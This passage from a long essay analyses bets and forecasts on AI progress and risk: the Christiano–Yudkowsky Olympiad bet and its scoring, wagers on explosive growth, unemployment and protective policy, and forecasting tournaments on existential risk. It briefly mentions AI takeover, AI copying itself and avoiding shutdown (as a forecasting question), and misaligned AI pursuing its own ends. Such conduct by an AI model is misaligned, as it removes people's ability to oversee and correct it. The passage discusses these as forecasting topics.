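Yudkowsky had suggested the $10 trillion model and the rich programmers because they sounded more like Christiano's future than his own, but Christiano didn't recognise them as his predictions. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed a softer version, such as a training run costing $1 billion. He assumed Yudkowsky thought this much less likely than he did. He accepted that the bet wouldn't refute either man's worldview, since evidence usually undermines a worldview only modestly. They didn't make that bet either.

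The question about profits failed because the two men cared about different things. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. Yudkowsky could easily imagine translation suddenly becoming much better and more popular, or romantic chatbots becoming much more charming. But he wasn't sure anyone could charge much for the improvement, and he suspected Christiano could find a precedent for whatever profits appeared. If the technology improved suddenly while revenue grew smoothly, both could say events had gone as they expected.

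Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about economic growth, and Christiano tried to write a bet on it. He would win if output doubled in four years. But Yudkowsky predicted that the world would end first, so he needed a way to win before then. In a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end looked too close for another four years of progress. One sign might be growth of 50 per cent in a year, following a year of less than 10 per cent. Another might be AI systems improving AI so fast that there was clearly no time left for a slower boom.

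Christiano found this unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would be paid right before the end, on rather arbitrary conditions. Yudkowsky expected the money to become worthless at about that time. A deadline of 2045 would let him win by waiting, but he thought he might well be dead by then. A later deadline would lead Christiano to give the doubling a higher probability, but would make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

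Forecasters who didn't need to pay each other had less trouble with the question. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's gradual version a 69 per cent chance, down about 4 points from before the debate. The arguments had apparently changed a few users' minds, though nobody could yet say whether they were right to change them.

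### A gold medal by 2025

The two men finally found a disagreement in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. A gold medal usually requires about five correct solutions. AI researchers had already proposed a "grand challenge" of building a system that could win one.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be at all surprised to see such a system in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1 per cent. When somebody pointed out that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8 per cent chance of being met by 2025, Yudkowsky answered that his own figure was at least 16 per cent. He had thought about it only briefly, and later said he had doubled a forecast that struck him as absurd. Christiano began at under 4 per cent for the end of 2025. He raised this to 8 per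 cent after looking through some past papers and finding that contestants had won gold by solving only four problems more often than he remembered.

Christiano (2022) published the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The two staked credibility rather than money on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, within the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent.

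They also dropped the grand challenge's rule that developers had to make their AI public before the contest. Yudkowsky didn't want to lose because a company had kept a capable system to itself, and Christiano didn't care whether anyone released it. Their wordings still differed slightly. Yudkowsky's original forecast was about whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, so a system finished that October could have satisfied his version but not Christiano's.

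### Scoring the bet

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08, or 2, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If none did, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.10, which is 0.13 bits in Christiano's favour. An observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky 67 per cent of her trust after a gold, or Christiano 52 per cent after four years without one.

Yudkowsky stood to gain so much more because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano would have deserved only a little credit for being 92 per cent sure that there would be no gold, which Yudkowsky thought 84 per cent likely. He would have needed almost eight such wins to make up for one loss. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he therefore invited Yudkowsky to raise his figure if he wanted more credit for a gold. At 32 per cent, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits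 if he was right, but lost 0.44 bits if he was wrong. Yudkowsky didn't raise it, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16 per cent.

One commenter translated the scores into play money. Each man starts with 1,000, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333, twice Christiano's 667. If none does, Christiano leads by only 1,037 to 963.

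By their own estimates, both men could expect only a small gain from this bet. Christiano's average gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was about 0.05 bits. At that rate, they would need around a hundred independent bets of the same kind before the better forecaster could expect to lead by 20 to 1. Christiano acknowledged that learning from such bets is slow and said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of them.

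Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, people who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had studied the question much, and proposed a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

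He also admitted he was uneasy about his side of the bet. He believed most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would have put the chance of a gold above 16 per cent. Many of them had no particular sympathy for Yudkowsky's views on doom, so a gold would also be a success for conventional opinion in the field. Christiano said he would have loved Yudkowsky to be the one making the unusual prediction.

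### What Christiano expected to learn

Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold would change his mind, which makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he said his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard, or abrupt, takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. A gold would suggest that progress depended more on how much engineering effort people chose to put in than on gradual increases in model size. It would also support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, because Christiano thought he understood the field well enough to have good reason to be surprised by a gold.

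If he gave gold an 8 per cent chance overall, and seeing it would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, he must have given gold about a 13 per cent chance in a world heading for a hard takeoff and about 6 per cent otherwise. Gold was therefore about 2.3 times as likely, in his view, if a hard takeoff was coming. By the same figures, four years without a gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30 to about 28 per cent.

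Christiano listed at least as many things the bet would not show. He called it mostly a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, since he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test whether trends continue, because there was almost no trend in Olympiad results. It also couldn't test his belief that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable industries, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic importance. He thought many other questions would bear on these matters, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one on which they disagreed.

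This second list weakens the first. Christiano's theory allows for sudden success in a neglected field, so it is hard to see why such a success should be 2.3 times as likely if takeoff is going to be abrupt. His figures were rough, though, and he prefaced both with "maybe".

### The result

In July 2024 Google's AlphaProof system solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. Christiano had given a bronze or silver perhaps a 20 per cent chance. He had said that such a result wouldn't change his mind, and that Yudkowsky would earn no credit for it unless he made a separate forecast.

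A year later Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that a Manifold market on the question had jumped to 93 per cent after OpenAI's announcement. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

Christiano's other forecast did better. He had given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. To avoid arguing afterwards about which problem was hardest, he decided in advance to use problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either of those cases, he would use problem 3.

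In 2024 Christiano's rule selected problem 3 as the hardest, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3, though it solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants had managed. It also took far longer than the contest allows. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it. No AI had come close in 2022 or 2023, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4 per cent chance did not happen.

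Someone who remembered only the phrase "hardest problem" could reasonably think that Christiano lost this forecast in 2024. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, readers with experience of the contest had warned him that his rule might pick a problem that was hard for people and easy for machines. Instead, the rule helped him by excluding a problem that a machine could solve.

Christiano gained no bits for being right, because Yudkowsky never gave a competing probability. If Yudkowsky had said 8 per cent, Christiano would have gained only about 0.06 bits. But the two results together fit what Christiano had said in 2022, that solving the hardest problems would be much harder for machines than winning a gold medal.

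### How much the gold medal showed about AI

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new ability, because the problems that year were unusual. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems the models solved, and 50, a level he calls "brutal", to the one they missed. A typical contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

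Existing systems had already reached this level. By May 2025 a version of Google's Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. When testers gave the 2025 Olympiad problems to already available models, the best one solved the problem rated 25 in one of four attempts and earned partial credit on two other problems. According to Epoch AI, the five solved problems could mostly be solved by doing the obvious thing, while the sixth required so much creativity that no language model even found the right answer.

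Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The models could submit only one solution to each problem, and they produced five complete proofs without a logical gap. Computers can't automatically check proofs written in ordinary language, so the result suggested that AI companies were learning to train models on work that is hard to verify.

Yudkowsky still won the bet. Epoch AI was comparing the new models with others a few months older, whereas the bet compared them with what he and Christiano had expected in early 2022. If models could nearly win gold by the spring of 2025, the ability that Christiano had thought unlikely arrived slightly earlier than the medals suggest.

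The easy problems make the win less informative about what AI could do. Christiano had pointed out in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that an AI would have four chances and that its best hope was for one contest to suit machines, which is roughly what happened. If the exam had included two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four, enough for gold in some years but only silver in others. But Christiano had already allowed for such luck in his 8 per cent forecast, so he can't use it as an excuse.

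By October 2026, OpenAI had gone far beyond school contests. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

### From a medal to alignment

When the market resolved, one commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". In 2022, Alexander had written in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that he hadn't followed the discussion far enough to see how the bet was connected to the debate, but that if an AI won, readers should "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess".

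The medal may not be evidence of how hard alignment is. It would be evidence that alignment is hard only if it was likelier in that case than if alignment is easy, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave a reason to think it was. Companies would be just as keen to build a model that is good at mathematics in either case, and a model can solve Olympiad problems without being aligned. The direct likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, although the two forecasters' probabilities for the medal differed by a factor of 2.

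The medal could still matter indirectly, as evidence about the speed of takeoff. Suppose an observer thinks that serious efforts at alignment would fail half the time in an abrupt takeoff and a fifth of the time in a gradual one. If she starts with Christiano's 30 per cent chance of an abrupt takeoff, she expects failure 29 per cent of the time. If she accepts his full shift to 50 per cent, her estimate of failure rises to 35 per cent. If she instead multiplies her odds of an abrupt takeoff by 1.05, the factor preferred by the more cautious commenter, her estimate rises to 29.3 per cent.

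## Bets and forecasts on growth, jobs and policy

In August 2026 five people agreed to bet a total of $300,000 on economic growth, far more than anyone had put into a prepaid bet on doom. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on very fast growth in the United States, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. At those odds, MacAskill's side would break even on average with a 20 per cent chance of winning. Tabarrok, who had called a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he didn't think either side was bullshitting, and that he would side with Moll.

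### Growth of 15 per cent in a year

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which use official figures for real GDP per person (the country's output, adjusted for inflation, divided by its population). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, this figure is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached up to a year before.

Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, a recovery from a recession does not count. If output per person fell by a fifth and then returned to its old level, it would have grown by 25 per cent from the bottom, but Moll and Ho would owe nothing. A slower boom would not count either. Growth of 12 per cent a year for three years would make Americans 40 per cent richer, but MacAskill would still lose.

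Government statisticians revise GDP as more data arrive, so the parties had to decide which figure counts. The bet settles as soon as any official release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions can't reopen it. Moll and Ho would lose $240,000 on a first estimate of 16 per cent, even if statisticians later cut it to 13. They would also lose if a first estimate of 13 per cent later rose to 16 while the bet was still open, so the rule slightly favours MacAskill's side. If a release puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties use the third official estimate for that quarter. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides, but the parties have put off choosing one.

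The terms don't cover extinction. If AI kills everyone before either side has won, nobody pays, so a pessimist who bets on fast growth needn't count doom as a loss. Suppose she gives that outcome a 30 per cent chance, and gives fast growth happening first a chance of *f*. For each dollar staked, she wins $4 with probability *f* and loses $1 with probability 0.7 − *f*, so she breaks even when *f* is 14 per cent. The 20 per cent in the terms is therefore the chance of fast growth given that the bet is settled.

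Moll's side would win after most lesser disasters, such as a war started by AI that halved output. MacAskill's side asked for a clause counting only humans as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. With population counted that way, MacAskill's side would win if 14 per cent of Americans died and output held steady, because output per person would rise by about 16 per cent. But output could hardly hold steady through so many deaths unless machines were already doing most of the work.

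The 15 per cent threshold is far above the growth most forecasters expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of about 2.5 per cent. Economists expected only 3.5 per cent even if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These forecasts are averages over several years, and MacAskill needs only one year at the threshold, but the gap is still large.

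Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Moll could therefore expect superintelligence within a few years and still take his side of the bet if he thought factories, regulation and habit would hold growth back.

The bet is an even worse guide to views on doom. Yudkowsky expected roughly ordinary growth until the world ended, so his theory favors Moll's side. Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders who called stories of doom unfalsifiable, bets on explosive growth. A win for MacAskill would therefore support the optimist Barnett's view of growth over the pessimist Yudkowsky's. Yet MacAskill, though on the same side as Barnett, takes the danger seriously enough that if he wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

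Barnett's bets date from 2023. Under the terms Caplan gives in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak. He has a similar bet with Ted Sanders, which he can also win if world energy use grows that fast. Caplan replied that bottlenecks, especially political ones, would prevent such growth. He asked how output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade, though the terms require output to rise by only 30 per cent.

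The parties to these earlier bets dealt better with the falling value of money. The 2026 stakes are adjusted only for consumer prices, so $40,000 may matter much less to people made rich by explosive growth. Barnett and Caplan instead defined their stakes as $500 and $2,000 worth of American shares at July 2023 prices, so the winnings will soar if AI makes share prices soar. The bet lapses if either man dies, so an AI catastrophe that killed either of them would cancel it.

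### Feast, famine and unemployment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy drastically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of a bet that covers both possibilities. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000, so Karnofsky breaks even on average if the chance of either outcome occurring is about 17 per cent.

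Output must grow by about 7.2 per cent a year to quadruple in 20 years. If it keeps doubling every 25 years, it will rise by only about three quarters in that time. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost over every previous 20-year period.

Caplan is also the judge. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output crossed either line, regardless of official statistics. The standard is generous, but Caplan stands to lose $5,000 and a famous winning record if he rules for Karnofsky. He has promised to count strange kinds of production. For example, if misaligned AI systems built huge amounts of equipment in space for their own purposes, that would count as a feast even if no human benefited.

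Karnofsky could win the bet through either feast or famine, so taking his side doesn't necessarily mean expecting a catastrophe. Someone who gives feast an 18 per cent chance and famine 2 per cent should take his side, and so should someone who reverses those figures. The famine also needn't involve AI, so one caused by a nuclear war would count. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, no money changes hands, although backup judges, beginning with Tabarrok, will still name a winner. If a disaster killed half of humanity at random, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the two was dead.

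Bets on jobs settle sooner. In May 2025 Grilo, who had bet Colbourn that AI wouldn't kill everyone, made a second bet with David Manheim, one of the "superforecasters" whom the company Good Judgment recognises for their exceptional forecasting records. Under the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo donates $2,000 to an organisation Manheim chooses if American unemployment averages more than 8 per cent in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to one Grilo chooses. Manheim therefore breaks even on average if the chance of unemployment that high is one in three.

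Manheim said he made the bet because he expected AI to advance quickly and was gloomy about American economic policy under Trump and the rising odds of a recession. He could therefore win even if AI replaced no one. He also called the bet a hedge, since the money would be worth more to him if he was right. He said he had no large edge at these odds and mostly wanted his pessimism on the record.

Dan Keys, commenting on the bet, wished that people would bet only when they expected a good profit. He argued that other people learn less from a bet if both sides accept roughly fair odds just to get it made. Thomas Kwa agreed, noting that Grilo was offering the same 2 to 1 for 2029, when AI would have had two more years to take people's jobs. He thought Manheim should have got at least 3 to 1 for 2027, which would have lowered Manheim's break-even probability to 25 per cent.

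So far Grilo looks likely to win. Fortune (2026) reported that the unemployment rate was 4.2 per cent in June 2026 and quoted Anthropic's Peter McCrory as seeing no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. The bet depends on the average for the year, so a rate that started 2027 at 5 per cent would have to climb steadily to more than 11 per cent by December for Grilo to lose.

A higher threshold would exclude ordinary recessions. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the economy would be normal in February 2029, which he wins only if several conditions all hold, including unemployment no higher than 18 per cent. When people objected that he could hardly lose on that condition, he replied that unemployment had reached about 15 per cent a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that such a shock wouldn't break.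 On Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, traders gave him a 61 per cent chance of being right on every condition. The other 39 per cent could reflect fear of AI or of another pandemic.

| Bet | Stake on upheaval | Stake against | Upheaval means | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders, 2023 | $1,000 in shares | $4,000 in shares | World output or energy use 30% above its previous peak in one year, by 2043 | 20% |
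| Barnett and Caplan, 2023 | $500 in shares | $2,000 in shares | World output 30% above its previous peak in one year, by 2043 | 20% |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | $1,000 | $5,000 | World output four times or half its 2024 level, by the end of 2044 | 17% |
| Manheim and Grilo, 2025 | $1,000 | $2,000 | US unemployment above 8% on average in 2027 | 33% |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side, 2026 | $60,000 | $240,000 | US output per person 15% above its previous peak in a year, by the end of 2033 | 20% |

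Grilo has had trouble finding more opponents. Kwa said there was more than a 25 per cent chance that world energy use would grow by 25 per cent in some year before 2035. Grilo offered to pay $12,000 if this happened, in return for $4,000 if it did not, so Kwa would break even on average if the chance were exactly 25 per cent. Kwa thought the bet was slightly favourable but declined, reasoning that financial markets would probably give better odds on something so unlikely, and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

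Grilo also offered to bet against superintelligence arriving by the end of 2028, with the outcome decided by how a Metaculus question resolved. A commenter called JBlack doubted that people who expected it sooner would accept, since many of them think civilisation may not survive long enough for them to be paid. Superintelligence might also exist in 2027 without anyone recognising it until 2030, or Metaculus might close. Grilo offered a later date and was willing to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed its criteria, but neither concession addressed the risk that the winner would not live to collect.

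### Betting that protective policy passes

In 2026 Simon Lermen proposed that pessimists bet on good news, such as the American government imposing a moratorium on data centres before 2030, the United States and China signing a meaningful agreement on the most advanced AI, or Congress passing an AI safety law. A pessimist expects to live longer if one of these happens, so she would win money when she has more use for it and lose money when she is less likely to live to spend it.

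Suppose Nora can pay 10 cents for a share that pays $1 if a moratorium passes, and she agrees with the 10 per cent chance that this price implies. She thinks humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the moratorium passes and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 35 per cent (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). If she saves $100, she has a 35 per cent chance of living to use it, so it is worth $35 to her. If she spends the $100 on 1,000 shares instead, there is an 8 per cent chance that the moratorium passes and she lives to spend $1,000, so the shares are worth $80 to her.

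She would expect to gain at any price up to about 23 cents (0.08/0.35), the probability that the moratorium has passed given that she is still alive. An optimist who also gives the moratorium a 10 per cent chance, but isn't worried about doom, would sell her shares at 15 cents. Both would expect to gain because they disagree about what happens without a moratorium, even though they think it equally likely to pass.

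But Nora gains only if she would otherwise have saved the money. If she would have spent the $100 on a holiday this year, she is giving up something worth $100 to her for shares worth $80. Lermen's bet therefore suits pessimists who save, and those who want to spend would be better off with a prepaid bet.

One reader objected that money may matter most when policy partly succeeds. The reader argued that donations to AI safety would achieve little if excellent policies passed, because the danger would be over, or if nothing came close to passing, because doom would be nearly certain.

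This can change which side of the bet someone should take. Suppose Nora wants the moratorium to pass and plans to give her winnings to AI safety. She thinks a dollar will do 50 cents' worth of good if the moratorium passes, $2 worth if it narrowly fails, and 20 cents' worth if it never comes close. If the chances are 10, 20 and 70 per cent, a dollar she keeps does 59 cents' worth of good on average (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.14). A share that pays $1 if the moratorium passes does only 5 cents' worth on average, so she shouldn't pay more than about 8.5 cents for it. If shares sell for 10 cents, she should bet against the moratorium even though she wants it to pass.

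Lermen answered that he was mainly thinking of money to spend selfishly. With that restriction, the argument works for someone who wants a long retirement, but not for someone like Colbourn, who took money from Grilo to fund a campaign. Another reader pointed out that even money meant for selfish spending might be worth little if good policy led to an aligned superintelligence that made nearly everything abundant.

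Such bets could also mislead people who use the market price as a forecast. If pessimists bid the price up from 10 cents towards 23, officials might conclude that the moratorium was more than twice as likely as it was. Traders who cared only about profit could correct this by selling, but a small market may not have enough of them. Nora's purchase also wouldn't reveal what she thinks about doom, since she may pay 15 cents because she expects a moratorium to save lives, or only because she thinks it has a 20 per cent chance.

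The bet also creates an incentive to defeat the policy. A reader complained that a pessimist who bets $100 on a moratorium offers a $100 bounty to anyone who blocks it, and ties up money she could have spent on passing it. But the bet adds as much to her own incentive to campaign as to her opponents'. At 10 cents a share, her $100 is matched by $900 from the other side and the winner takes the whole $1,000, so each side is $1,000 better off if it wins than if it loses. Sums this small won't influence a company that wants to build data centres, though a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars might.

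### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Asking people for their probabilities without a bet avoids the problem of paying them after doom, but they then lose nothing by being careless. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward careful forecasts on questions whose answers come too late or never. An organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two separate groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median answer, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions.

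The idea is that strangers trying to give the same answer will find it easiest to agree on the true one. If Anna expects the other group to research a question carefully, her best guess at their answer is the one her own careful research supports. The organiser can pay her straight away, without waiting until 2100.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also agree on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and if everyone expects careful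 people to reach the same conclusion.

That second condition fails for doom, because pessimists and optimists who have studied the question for years give very different answers. Suppose Anna privately puts doom at 30 per cent but expects the other group's median to be 1 per cent. She maximises her prize by writing 1 per cent, so the organiser learns her prediction of the other group's median rather than her own estimate of doom.

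The method has other weaknesses. A forecaster has an incentive to ignore anything she knows that the other group probably doesn't, and friends in opposite groups can agree on an answer in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest using large, anonymous teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5 per cent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander was excited by the method but thought it was less obviously free from bias than a prediction market.

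The researchers also tested the method on questions with checkable answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast things such as vaccinations, oil prices and the weather for the end of the month. Some could win prizes for matching the real outcome, others for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest entered a random draw. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third group's. On the full range of each person's forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel scored slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the outcome. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But these forecasters could look up past data, such as last week's oil price, and no similar record exists for superintelligence.

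The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Philip Tetlock help to run, used a related measure in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and predicted what other people would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others' answers put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7 per cent. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent.

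The people who understood their opponents best may have seen through the arguments for doom, or they may have held more ordinary views. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps someone with ordinary views guess the average and misleads someone with unusual views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it. A pessimist could misjudge other people's views in this way and still be right about AI.

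They also found that these believers' forecasts were extreme only over the long range. This helps explain why pessimists and optimists find so little to bet on.

### Looking for a question both sides care about

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to design a test of their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11 pessimists and 11 optimists took part. The pessimists were experts recommended by the project's funder and other effective altruists. Nine of the optimists were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and argued by video. The typical optimist put in 80 hours and the typical pessimist 31.

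In a debate between AI pessimists and optimists, both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median pessimist's estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the median optimist's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. This small convergence owed little to the debate. Three of the six pessimists who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

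The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pessimist and a typical optimist by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

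The answer to a question can change one person's forecast a lot without bringing the two sides closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a pessimist who puts the chance of doom at 25 per cent and an event with a one in five chance. If the event happens, her forecast drops to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7. An optimist at 1 per cent might have a different, equally important question, whose answer would move him to 3.4 or 0.4 per cent. Pessimists mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while optimists wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI that sought power. Questions about near-term economic effects weren't strong for either group. Bets on growth and unemployment may therefore do little to settle arguments about doom, however carefully worded.

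One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This makes sense if peers would change their minds only after learning something important, but it could also mean that people adjust their views to fit in. The researchers couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The pessimists saw a 40 per cent chance, and the optimists a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years. They differed most over speed. The typical pessimist expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical optimist by 2450. A bet that ends in 2033 would do little to settle that disagreement,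 because both dates fall after it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI, because a takeover would probably leave some people alive and the economy booming. If he is right, a takeover could also win MacAskill's bet. Rosenberg had already pointed out in the same discussion that the institute also asked about more than 60 per cent of humanity dying within five years. The pessimists gave that a 32 per cent chance and the optimists 1 per cent, so the two groups would still have been far apart under a softer definition.

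By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, including an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had generally been less worried about AI than experts, so their larger error counts somewhat against their judgement of the risk.

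Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple forecast that current trends would continue. The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. So far, the groups' track records give little reason to trust one side over the other.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1. But it would favour them only on when such systems arrive. The pessimists and optimists in the 2023 project already agreed that powerful AI was coming, and disagreed about whether people would survive it.

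## Predicting the end without predicting the path

Pessimists often say they can foresee how AI development will end more easily than the events leading up to it. A prediction of how it will end is an endpoint claim, meaning that it describes the outcome of a process but few of the steps on the way. If endpoint claims can be reasonable, a pessimist may have a good excuse for not betting on what happens in AI next year.

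### What Yudkowsky declined to forecast

Yudkowsky is willing to bet, and has made two prepaid bets on doom as well as the Olympiad bet. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued online about takeoff speeds, Christiano offered bets about 2025, and Yudkowsky asked which ones they would disagree on. But Yudkowsky didn't claim to know how AI would develop over the next few years. He said his "more confident statements" were about what happens after AI, in his metaphor, rises out of the atmosphere "and the turbulence subsides".

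Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet on Codex, a coding assistant OpenAI had recently released. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two and lots of programmers adopted it. If he had to bet on some product's income jumping, he would pick one like Codex in a lightly regulated industry, but he called any such bet "a hard sell". He said he might be persuaded to let Christiano describe how Codex would develop, and to bet on "literally anything else but that".

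One of Yudkowsky's defenders later wrote that Yudkowsky claims no secret insight into how the field changes from year to year, and that if he thought he had any, he would have been publishing near-term forecasts since 2010 to demonstrate it. A researcher who writes as TurnTrout reported that Soares has been no easier to bet with and that an attempt to agree on a bet with him "went nowhere".

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick in tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's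 easy call about AI is that, by default, whoever builds a superhuman system will lose control of it.

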